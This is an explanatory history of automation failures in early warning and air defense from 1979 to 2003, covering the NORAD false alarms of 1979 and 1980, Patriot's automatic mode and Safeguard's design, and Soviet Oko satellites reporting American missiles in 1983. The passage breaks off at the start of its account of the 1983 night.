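# Automation failures in early warning and air defense, 1979 to 2003

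## How do warning and air defense systems decide that an attack is under way?

An early warning system is a network of satellites, radars and computers that detects missile launches and reports them to military and political leaders. An air defense system protects a smaller area, mostly against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, and includes the weapons to shoot them down. Both use machines to turn faint signals, such as heat from a rocket motor or a radar echo, into a warning that an attack may be under way. People then have minutes, sometimes only one, to decide whether to believe the warning.

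In four episodes between 1979 and 2003, the machines, the people or both misjudged whether an attack was under way. In November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters for missile warning, displayed Soviet attacks that were not happening. Officers called off the resulting alerts, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and indicated incoming American missiles, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The officer on duty doubted the warning. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado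 and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq, as Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

### From a rocket plume to the president

The American warning chain of 1980 started with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a burning rocket motor. Computers compared its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, ground radars were supposed to find the missile itself, as a solid object moving along a path. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated that year's alarms, treated this pairing as a critical design feature. A fire or reflection that resembles a rocket plume in infrared gives a radar nothing to track. Much of the chain's safety depended on this independent confirmation between sensors that work on different physical principles.

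Four command posts received the data: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose equipment sent processed results to the other three posts. This arrangement allowed a common-mode failure, in which one fault corrupts several channels that are supposed to check each other.

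People then passed the warning up through three telephone conferences of increasing seniority. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference whenever a detection needed explaining. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. For the first half of 1980, Hart and Goldwater report 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. A possible threat therefore came up about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in the first half of 1980. The NORAD commander ended each conference by judging whether a threat was present.

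If he thought one was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order first steps to help forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these conferences in 1979 and 1980. The final step was the missile attack conference, which included the president. Nobody had convened one as of October 1980. But under a February 1977 White House notification table, published by the National Security Archive, a NORAD assessment of medium or high confidence immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. The senior person on the line could then ask for the president.

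In one of the four, the chain worked roughly as its designers intended. In March 1980 Soviet forces test-fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands. The sensors correctly detected the launches, and only the missiles' destination was in doubt. For one missile, the computed "fan", the area where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum released by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon center convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. Five minutes later officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, and they closed the conference.

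In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer said that normally nobody takes significant action until a source other than the satellites verifies the sighting, unless a single source provides early and substantial evidence. Limiting the rule to "significant" action leaves room for preparation. In the March 1980 case, SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. Commanders were willing to start bomber engines on thin evidence because crews could shut them down again.

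### The time budget

A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, gives the clearest timetable of those minutes. It describes the arrangements of 2019, when US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) had taken over SAC's role, but the flight time and basic steps are the same.

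| Minutes after launch | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A satellite detects the plume and sends data to the command posts | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–10 | Communication links connect the conference | Officers alert the president if confidence is medium or high; the STRATCOM commander presents the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Warning teams confirm the attack |
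| 10–17 | | The president deliberates and may consult advisers |
| 17–20 | Links carry the launch order to the forces | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon war room sends the order |
| 20–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 27–30 | | The first Russian warheads explode |

In Blair's timetable, the president has seven minutes to decide. Detection, assessment and briefing take the first ten minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles before warheads arrive takes the last ten, from minute 17 to minute 27. The seven-minute figure is consistent with the "three to seven minutes" that Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defense secretary, gave in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes in its account of the 1979 alarm. The radar evidence arrives after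 the briefing, while the president is already deliberating, so for some of the seven minutes he or she may have only satellite evidence.

The ground radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and by 1979 infrared satellites had raised that to between 25 and 30. Submarines cancelled much of that gain, because a missile fired from close to the coast arrives far sooner. In October 1979, a false report of such a launch off Oregon reached the White House aide William Odom. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

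Planners allow for a decision in so short a time because of launch on warning, which means ordering a nuclear reply on the evidence of sensors, before any warhead has exploded. An enemy can destroy missiles in fixed silos if their owner waits. Excerpts from a 1968 SAC history, published by the National Security Archive, describe firing on warning as the best military answer to a submarine strike on the silos, and the option entered the national war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Submarines at sea do not need to launch on warning, and in Blair's timetable they begin firing at minute 35 or later, after the first explosions on American soil. The pressure to decide quickly comes from the silos, the bombers on their runways, and the command posts and radars, many of which an opening strike from submarines could destroy.

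Blair has argued that adopting the option weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The Soviet Union also responded to the same fear of a strike on its leadership by developing a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. Under conditions such as lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. The details of how it worked remain uncertain because the Russian records are still secret.

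### From a radar echo to a shot

An air defense engagement follows a similar sequence, but one crew handles it at a few screens. In Patriot, the US Army's mobile system against aircraft and missiles, a radar scans the sky and a computer turns repeated echoes from one object into a track, a record with a number, position, speed and height. The computer also classifies the object by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

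Identification means deciding whether the track is friendly, hostile or neutral. The crew is supposed to draw on information the radar cannot supply, such as expected flights or reports from headquarters. One aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the battery sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply in an encrypted mode is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have lost power or the battery may lack the current codes. IFF can therefore clear a track, but it cannot give a Patriot crew independent confirmation of a threat, as the ground radars can for NORAD.

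The steps also overlap more than their names suggest. Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the identity check had already affected how the computer classified the object's type before the crew saw a symbol on the screen.

Rules of engagement then determine when the unit may fire. Permission normally comes from a higher headquarters, but a battery that appears to be under attack may be allowed to defend itself without asking. An operator can still abort the missile after launch. In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, which is too little time to convene a conference.

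### False alarms against misses

Every step in both chains has a threshold somewhere, a point at which the evidence becomes strong enough to pass on. Suppose a computer scores each infrared detection from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a missile plume. Real missiles score between 60 and 100, harmless sources such as fires and reflections between 0 and 75, and both spread evenly over their range. (The numbers are invented.)

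With the threshold at 75, harmless sources never trigger an alarm, but the system misses the 37.5 percent of missiles (15/40) that score between 60 and 75. With the threshold at 60, the system catches every missile, but 20 percent of harmless sources (15/75) trigger an alarm. A threshold of 70 gives 25 percent misses and about 7 percent false alarms. As long as the two ranges overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and moving it within the overlap reduces one error but increases the other. Better sensors or further evidence can separate the ranges.

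Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" for the satellites. The warning system of their day favored sensitivity at the first stage and relied on people in conferences to reject the false alarms, which is why there were thousands of calls. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are. Requiring a second sensor to agree cuts false alarms, but it raises the risk that a real attack goes unconfirmed because the radar detects it late or has already been destroyed. This risk is presumably why the 1985 confirmation rule had its exception.

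In air defense, software and orders set the threshold for deciding that an attack is under way. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make it less likely that a crew overlooks an unfamiliar missile, but more likely that an aircraft meets the criteria. Rules of engagement involve the same tradeoff, since permission to fire in self-defense lowers the threshold and an order to check with headquarters raises it.

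### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator turns away to answer a radio call just as the computer classifies a track as an incoming missile, a system in semi-automatic mode does not fire, and a real missile gets through. In automatic mode, the system launches an interceptor before the operator looks back, which can kill people if the track is actually an airliner.

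Engineers describe the operator's work in automatic mode as supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when necessary. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, objects that Patriot's automatic mode left operators little to supervise. It was close to all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

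In the American nuclear warning system, by contrast, computers detected possible attacks, compared the data and displayed the results. According to Hart and Goldwater, only trained personnel could direct any action in response, so no missiles would be launched if no one gave an order.

### Safeguard and the reason to automate

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older American ballistic missile defense system that had less time to respond. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to protect intercontinental missiles in North Dakota. It used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan for targets above the atmosphere and Sprint for those that had already re-entered it. In a December 1970 test, a Sprint reached its intercept point about ten seconds after launch, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

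According to *Chapter 4. Safeguard System* in the Bell Laboratories project history, the computers had to generate new commands every few milliseconds after each set of radar returns. No crew could control that process by hand. The computers identified and tracked incoming objects, assigned interceptors to them, calculated the meeting points, and issued the launch and guidance orders. Designers automated the tactical functions wherever that was feasible and affordable. The engineers' principle was that "man is a controller rather than an operator", and the sequence included no human action except releasing the system for use.

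Weapons release was the major exception, because the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, an article on the system's components, places the president at the head of the chain that could start or veto a response. Earlier Army nuclear weapons had relied on responsible officers close to the weapon. Safeguard needed a faster release than any system the Army's nuclear safety reviewers had seen, so its engineers fitted the missile cells with coded switches that a command center in Colorado could open remotely, as *Chapter 11. Data Processing System* describes. Operators could still monitor the battle and take manual control if required, but in practice the main human decision now came at the start, as a single permission that covered everything after it.

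Hawley considers this a reasonable choice for Safeguard. The system would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where little besides warheads would be coming down and commanders would accept almost any risk of error. A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard's. This account rests on Hawley's recollection of a conversation, but it would explain why he found the mode so out of place in a system that operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

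## How did false missile attacks appear on NORAD's screens in 1979 and 1980?

In the American warning system, computers prepared much of the evidence that people used to decide how to respond to an attack. NORAD's computer system, called 427M, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data from a test appeared on NORAD's live displays. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a failing chip put false counts of attacking missiles into routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts.

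### The 427M computers

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had issued three critical reports on NORAD's systems before it examined the alarms. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes 427M as 84 computers running more than ten million software instructions, in three segments. The communications segment connected NORAD with the sensors and the other command posts, and formatted and routed every message. A second segment processed and displayed missile warnings, and a third tracked satellites. The November error entered through the missile warning segment, and the June error entered through the communications segment.

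NORAD began planning the system in 1966. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told it to use the military's standard command computers. These Honeywell machines had too little capacity, and their software was poorly suited to processing data in real time. NORAD put off 49 warning requirements and spent nearly $3 million a year making the standard software work. The system was due to reach initial operating capability in 1976, but by 1981 the target date was November of that year.

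NORAD nevertheless brought 427M online in 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater. Engineers therefore tested new software on the same system that was used to detect an attack. NORAD officials had recognized the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but the National Security Archive reports that they did not get one for lack of funds.

### 9 November 1979

The most detailed official account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. It survives with two White House cover notes in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Brown gave the intervals between events but no clock time for the alarm.

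A test attack scenario appeared on NORAD's missile warning display. The system automatically passed such warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so the same attack appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. It looked like a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine missiles already in flight. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and they began the alerting and checking procedures for a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display was convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not seem to be a local glitch.

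Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD's display contradicted the data they received directly from some of the sensors. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Meanwhile, a senior officer in the Pentagon center convened a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody convened the missile attack conference that would have included the president.

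By then NORAD had alerted its interceptor units, and ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, with neither Carter nor Brown on board.

Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but it would have been very risky to deny an alert that many crews would have witnessed. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have merged the two episodes.

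Brown's figure of six minutes is harder to confirm. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive document release, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. The 1,400 could include Brown's 200, but the two accounts of the decision contradict each other. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. Their statement supports Brown, but both he and NORAD had reasons to present the response as sound.

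### Did someone load the wrong tape?

Engineers were testing NORAD's 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that a NORAD staff member had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live warning computer, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The State Department told the NATO allies in a cable that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake, but that no operator had made an error. A tape may therefore have been involved, but the documents do not show anyone loading it into the wrong machine.

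In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the Air Force chief of staff that he was unsure whether human error, computer error or both had caused the 1979 false alarm. He also acknowledged that "the precise mode of failure could not be replicated", which meant engineers had no direct way to test whether they had fixed it.

Brown told Carter that the error could not happen again because he had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, was unimpressed. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records that he wrote on the cover note, "It is not possible to figure out what happened."

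Test data entered the warning system as real data twice more within four months. Pentagon memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases. On 5 March 1980, during tests of a Pave Paws radar that was not yet in operation, the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during a satellite test, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station sent out test data as real. In memoranda of the same date, the Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator, while the Pentagon's research chief blamed an incorrect order from the station at Buckley in Colorado.

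Officers recognized both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. Organizers had notified all participants 72 hours before the second test and had opened a telephone line between them. Test data still entered the live system, which Brown had promised to prevent, but the advance notice helped officers recognize the data.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

The June alarms came from a different fault, which had already caused a minor false alert on 28 May. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no indication of a launch.

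SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers and had them start their engines, because his instructions at the time required this at any indication of attack. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Then SAC's display showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

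The crew of the emergency 747 at Andrews Air Force Base automatically began preparing for takeoff when it received the warning. By the time the plane had taxied into position, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens and the senior watch officer told it to stay on the ground, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. The Pacific Command's airborne command post did take off, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. Hart and Goldwater explain its flight as part of the routine that followed once officers convened a threat assessment conference.

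All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing. The missile counts followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and SAC and the Pentagon were receiving different ones. These inconsistencies made the June fault easier to recognize than the November one, which had shown a coherent attack on several displays.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source of the error. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the error came back while the lines to the other command posts were still connected. SAC crews started their engines again. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. The emergency 747 did not move this time, and officers did not hold a threat assessment conference. NORAD switched to a backup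 computer afterwards.

### How a chip could report an attack

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A device called a communications multiplexer assembled them after the main computers had analyzed the sensor data. An integrated circuit in the multiplexer failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that "000" could become "002" or "200". Both the positions of the twos and the command posts that received them were random.

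One plausible reason for the twos is that the usual computer codes for 0 and 2 differ by a single bit. In four binary digits, zero is 0000 and two is 0010. A chip that occasionally turned that bit on would change zeros into twos and nothing else.

The error arose after the analysis, so NORAD's own screens remained correct. Its officers had no display of what they were sending, so when SAC telephoned about the missiles, they could see only that the sensors had reported none. The staff at SAC and the Pentagon had received a message in the proper format for an attack warning.

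A simple parity check would have caught the change. In a parity check, the computer counts the ones in each digit's code before sending the message and adds a bit that records whether the count is even or odd. The code 0000 has no ones, so its count is even. If it arrives as 0010, the receiver finds an odd count and rejects the message. The computer has to add the bit before the message reaches the faulty part, because otherwise the bit would match the wrong digit. GAO found that NORAD's software had too few checks on outgoing warnings, and NORAD later added this kind of check, along with a stronger version.

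The best-known detail of the episode is that the failed chip cost 46 cents, but investigators were less certain that the chip was at fault than the publicity implied. In mid-June a Pentagon official still called it the "suspect" circuit. Contractors and laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as a cause, and Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip itself was responsible. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD's engineers had tested the circuit and could not make it fail a second time, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that this seems to conflict with the Senate report's account of NORAD reproducing the fault on 6 June, and suggests that later attempts may have failed. An intermittent fault could explain both results.

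The chip failure led bomber crews to start their engines only because the test message had the same format as a real warning, the software did not check outgoing messages, and SAC's controller had instructions to alert the bombers before comparing sources.

### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates's 1996 memoir describes one of these alarms as Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had recounted it to him. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, phoned Brzezinski to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told Odom to confirm the launch and make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to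 say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates gave no date in this passage, but he blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, so the National Security Archive placed the call on 9 November. UPI (2019) put the November alarm at 3 a.m., perhaps because the call had supposedly come at that hour. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also gives the November date for the call. A nearly identical article by Kimball (2019), which the Arms Control Association published within weeks of that one, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

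| Detail in Gates's story | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Call at 3 a.m. | Brown gives no hour for the alarm | First alarm at about 2:26 a.m. |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | More than 200 submarine missiles (Brown); 1,400 missiles in all (National Security Archive) | Two submarine missiles, then about 200 |
| SAC's planes | No nuclear-armed aircraft activated | Bomber and tanker crews started engines |
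| Other sensors showed nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Exercise tapes to blame | Simulated attack data | Faulty chip |

The hour and SAC's actions fit June 1980, but the tapes fit November 1979. The missile numbers match neither date. Like the June errors, 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, but the reported examples of those errors have three digits. Such an error could not have produced 250, which contains a five.

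Carter's reaction in November is further evidence that Brzezinski's near-call to him happened in June. In a note to Brown on Brown's memorandum, Carter wrote that the false alarm "was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian. If Brzezinski had been a minute away from telephoning Carter on the night of the November alarm, he would have been the obvious person to tell Carter the next morning.

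The June date for Odom's call to Brzezinski also has a problem. Hart and Goldwater write that on 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident, when all the command posts were already convinced that the data were false. Odom was on a conference call that night, and a National Security Archive headline quotes him as finding it "eerie". If he first heard of the missiles on that call, he had little reason to tell Brzezinski that an all-out attack was under way. The White House fact sheet on the incident, which Carter read two days later, mentions no call to Brzezinski.

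Odom certainly received one such call, about the false report of a launch off Oregon on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, he told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him on a missile threat conference at four in the morning. He said the duty officer should technically have started a different conference, which would have included Brzezinski and Brown. So Brzezinski was not on this call, and the report concerned only one missile.

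If there was a single call, June 1980 is the better date because it fits the hour of the call and the question about SAC's planes. Brzezinski or Gates could easily have mistakenly added the detail about the tapes from the more famous November alarm. But the escalation to 2,200 missiles and the last-minute word that the alarm was false depend on Gates's retelling of what Brzezinski remembered, and historians should not treat them as documented.

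### Brown's "human safeguards"

In the summer of 1980, Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". But he argued that "human safeguards", the people who read and judged the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". A State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), similarly argued that the computer worked only as a burglar alarm and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

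The record supports a narrower version of Brown's claim. Officers rejected all three false attacks within minutes, but they could do so because they had independent data from working satellites and radars, some of which sent it directly to SAC and the Pentagon. An officer who had only NORAD's display on 9 November would have had little reason to doubt it. In his November memorandum, Brown credited both the separate warning paths and the staff's judgment.

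Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Five years later GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible if GAO meant bomber alerts and the senators meant missile launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarms could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

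Odom also distrusted the official assurances. After the second June alarm, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission rather than leave the Joint Chiefs and SAC to review the problems alone. He wanted command arrangements that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

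Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June, after officers had decided that the data were false. They raised a problem that Brown's argument did not cover. If a real attack had begun while staff were still looking for the source of the error, they might have dismissed it as more false data. The officers' judgment had prevented a false alarm from becoming a disaster, but nobody had tested whether they would then recognize a genuine warning.

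### The Soviet protest

The Soviet leadership learned of the November alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. On 14 November 1979, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a message to Carter from the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev wrote that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that "there should be no errors in such matters". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had informed Carter, the defense secretary or any other responsible official.

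Carter's advisers disagreed about how seriously to take this. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. He feared the campaign could affect NATO's decision the following month on new nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could not really fault the Soviets for worrying. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, which may never have reached him, Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

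The sharper view prevailed, and on 4 December an American diplomat delivered a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. But Carter's note to Brown shows that Brezhnev was right on at least one point, since nobody had told the president immediately. The Soviets answered on 19 December that they had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

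Soviet officials raised the subject again after the June alarms. Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance, assured Dobrynin that human judgment would keep false signals from creating a danger of war. American reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might detect the American bombers preparing for takeoff, raise their own alert, and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

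## Why did Soviet satellites report American missiles in 1983?

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported five American missiles, probably because of sunlight reflected from clouds. NORAD's officers had rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because their satellites and radars showed no launches, but this time a satellite was the source of the error. Soviet ground radars could not yet check the report, because missiles just launched from the United States would still have been below their horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The evidence on Soviet procedure makes it unlikely that he prevented a nuclear war, although many writers have since credited him with doing so.

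### How Oko watched the missile fields

The satellite system, called Oko after an old Russian word for "eye", was meant to give Soviet leaders more time to decide on a response. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the ring of Soviet ground radars gave them as much as 15 minutes, and that satellites could extend this to perhaps 30.

Sunlight reflected from clouds, snow and water is bright in infrared, so a satellite that looks straight down for rocket plumes also detects these reflections. American warning satellites looked down and filtered out the background. The designers of the Soviet Oko system instead pointed its satellites at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space.

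This required an unusual orbit. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a long ellipse that took each satellite from about 600 kilometers above the Earth to about 39,700 and back twice a day. Each satellite moved slowly near the top of this orbit, so it spent hours high over northern Europe with the American missile fields at the edge of its view. Podvig's heights fit the 12-hour period that Forden and colleagues also report, but the heights Forden and colleagues give, 1,200 and 32,000 kilometers, would result in an orbit of less than ten hours.

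To avoid seeing a Minuteman missile's plume against the Earth, a satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as viewed from the point where the missile's engines burned out. Each satellite met this condition for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The designers planned for nine. Podvig's list of launches and lifetimes implies that seven were working in September 1983, enough for an average of 1.75 satellites watching the missile fields at any moment (7 × 6 / 24).

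Western analysts usually attributed the sideways view to poor Soviet infrared sensors. Podvig accepts that as one reason but adds others. The system only had to detect missiles launched from American territory, since Soviet planners did not think submarine missiles alone threatened their strategic forces. A satellite in a fixed position over the Americas would also have been out of sight of every control station on Soviet soil.

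The choice of wavelength also helped protect against reflections. Rocket exhaust consists largely of hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from the ground or from low clouds at the edge of the Earth crosses a long stretch of this air, so little of it reaches the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe Oko used one of these bands. The atmosphere also hides the missile until it has climbed to 10 to 15 kilometers at the shorter wavelength or 30 to 40 at the longer one, so the designers gave up roughly the first minute of detection in return for fewer false alarms.

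The satellites sent their images directly to Serpukhov-15, a control center about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow, where computers analyzed bright spots to identify missiles. The military put the system on combat duty in 1982, although it was still unreliable. Only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites were destroyed before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Podvig's account of the program's malfunctions and software problems relies on the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops from 1967 until he retired in 1986.

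### How sunlight could look like a launch

Forden and colleagues attribute the false report to sunlight reflected from clouds. In their reconstruction, Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, was approaching the top of its orbit, and scattered high clouds lay above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. Because these clouds were above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, the sunlight they reflected reached the satellite only slightly weakened.

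Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a small part of it reaches any one point. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected much more light toward the sensor. The sensor recorded a bright spot at the edge of the Earth, at a wavelength where the designers expected a missile's exhaust plume. The computers classified the spot as a launch and reported more launches as other clouds caught the light.

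Only the outline of this explanation appears to come from an official finding. A press summary by the National Security Archive cites a Washington Post report that an investigation had traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds. Podvig adds that the software could not properly handle such reflections. The specific satellite and missile field, the role of the equinox and the mirror-like clouds are all part of the reconstruction, which Forden and colleagues themselves call a guess. Their evidence is indirect. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep an additional satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it viewed the same missile fields from a different angle.

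The alignment they describe, with the satellite, Malmstrom and the sun on one line at the moment of the alarm, cannot be exact. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom runs nearly level with the ground there, so the sun would have had to be close to the horizon. But the alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow, which was early afternoon in Montana. The midday sun at an equinox stands at about 90 degrees minus the latitude, or about 42 degrees above the horizon at Malmstrom. Tilted cloud surfaces, or clouds farther north where the sun was lower, could still have reflected light toward the satellite, so their general explanation remains possible.

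Geoffrey Forden was also cautious about whether the designers should have foreseen the problem. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, he suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before. If so, the engineers would have had no example from that year of operation to test their software on.

American satellites used movement to distinguish missiles from reflections. They scanned the same area every ten seconds, and a missile had usually moved to another square of the image by the next scan. A natural bright spot had hardly moved, so the system could discard it. Forden and colleagues think a Soviet satellite could scan its field of view in three or four seconds, and that similar filtering was possible in principle. It is unclear whether the 1983 software compared successive images in this way.

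### The night of 26 September

The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the 1990s, when Votintsev mentioned it in his memoirs. Chatham House, a London policy institute, bases its account of the night mainly on interviews Petrov gave after that. Votintsev's memoirs are an important second source for the alarm itself, but historians depend largely on Petrov's own recollections for what he saw and thought.

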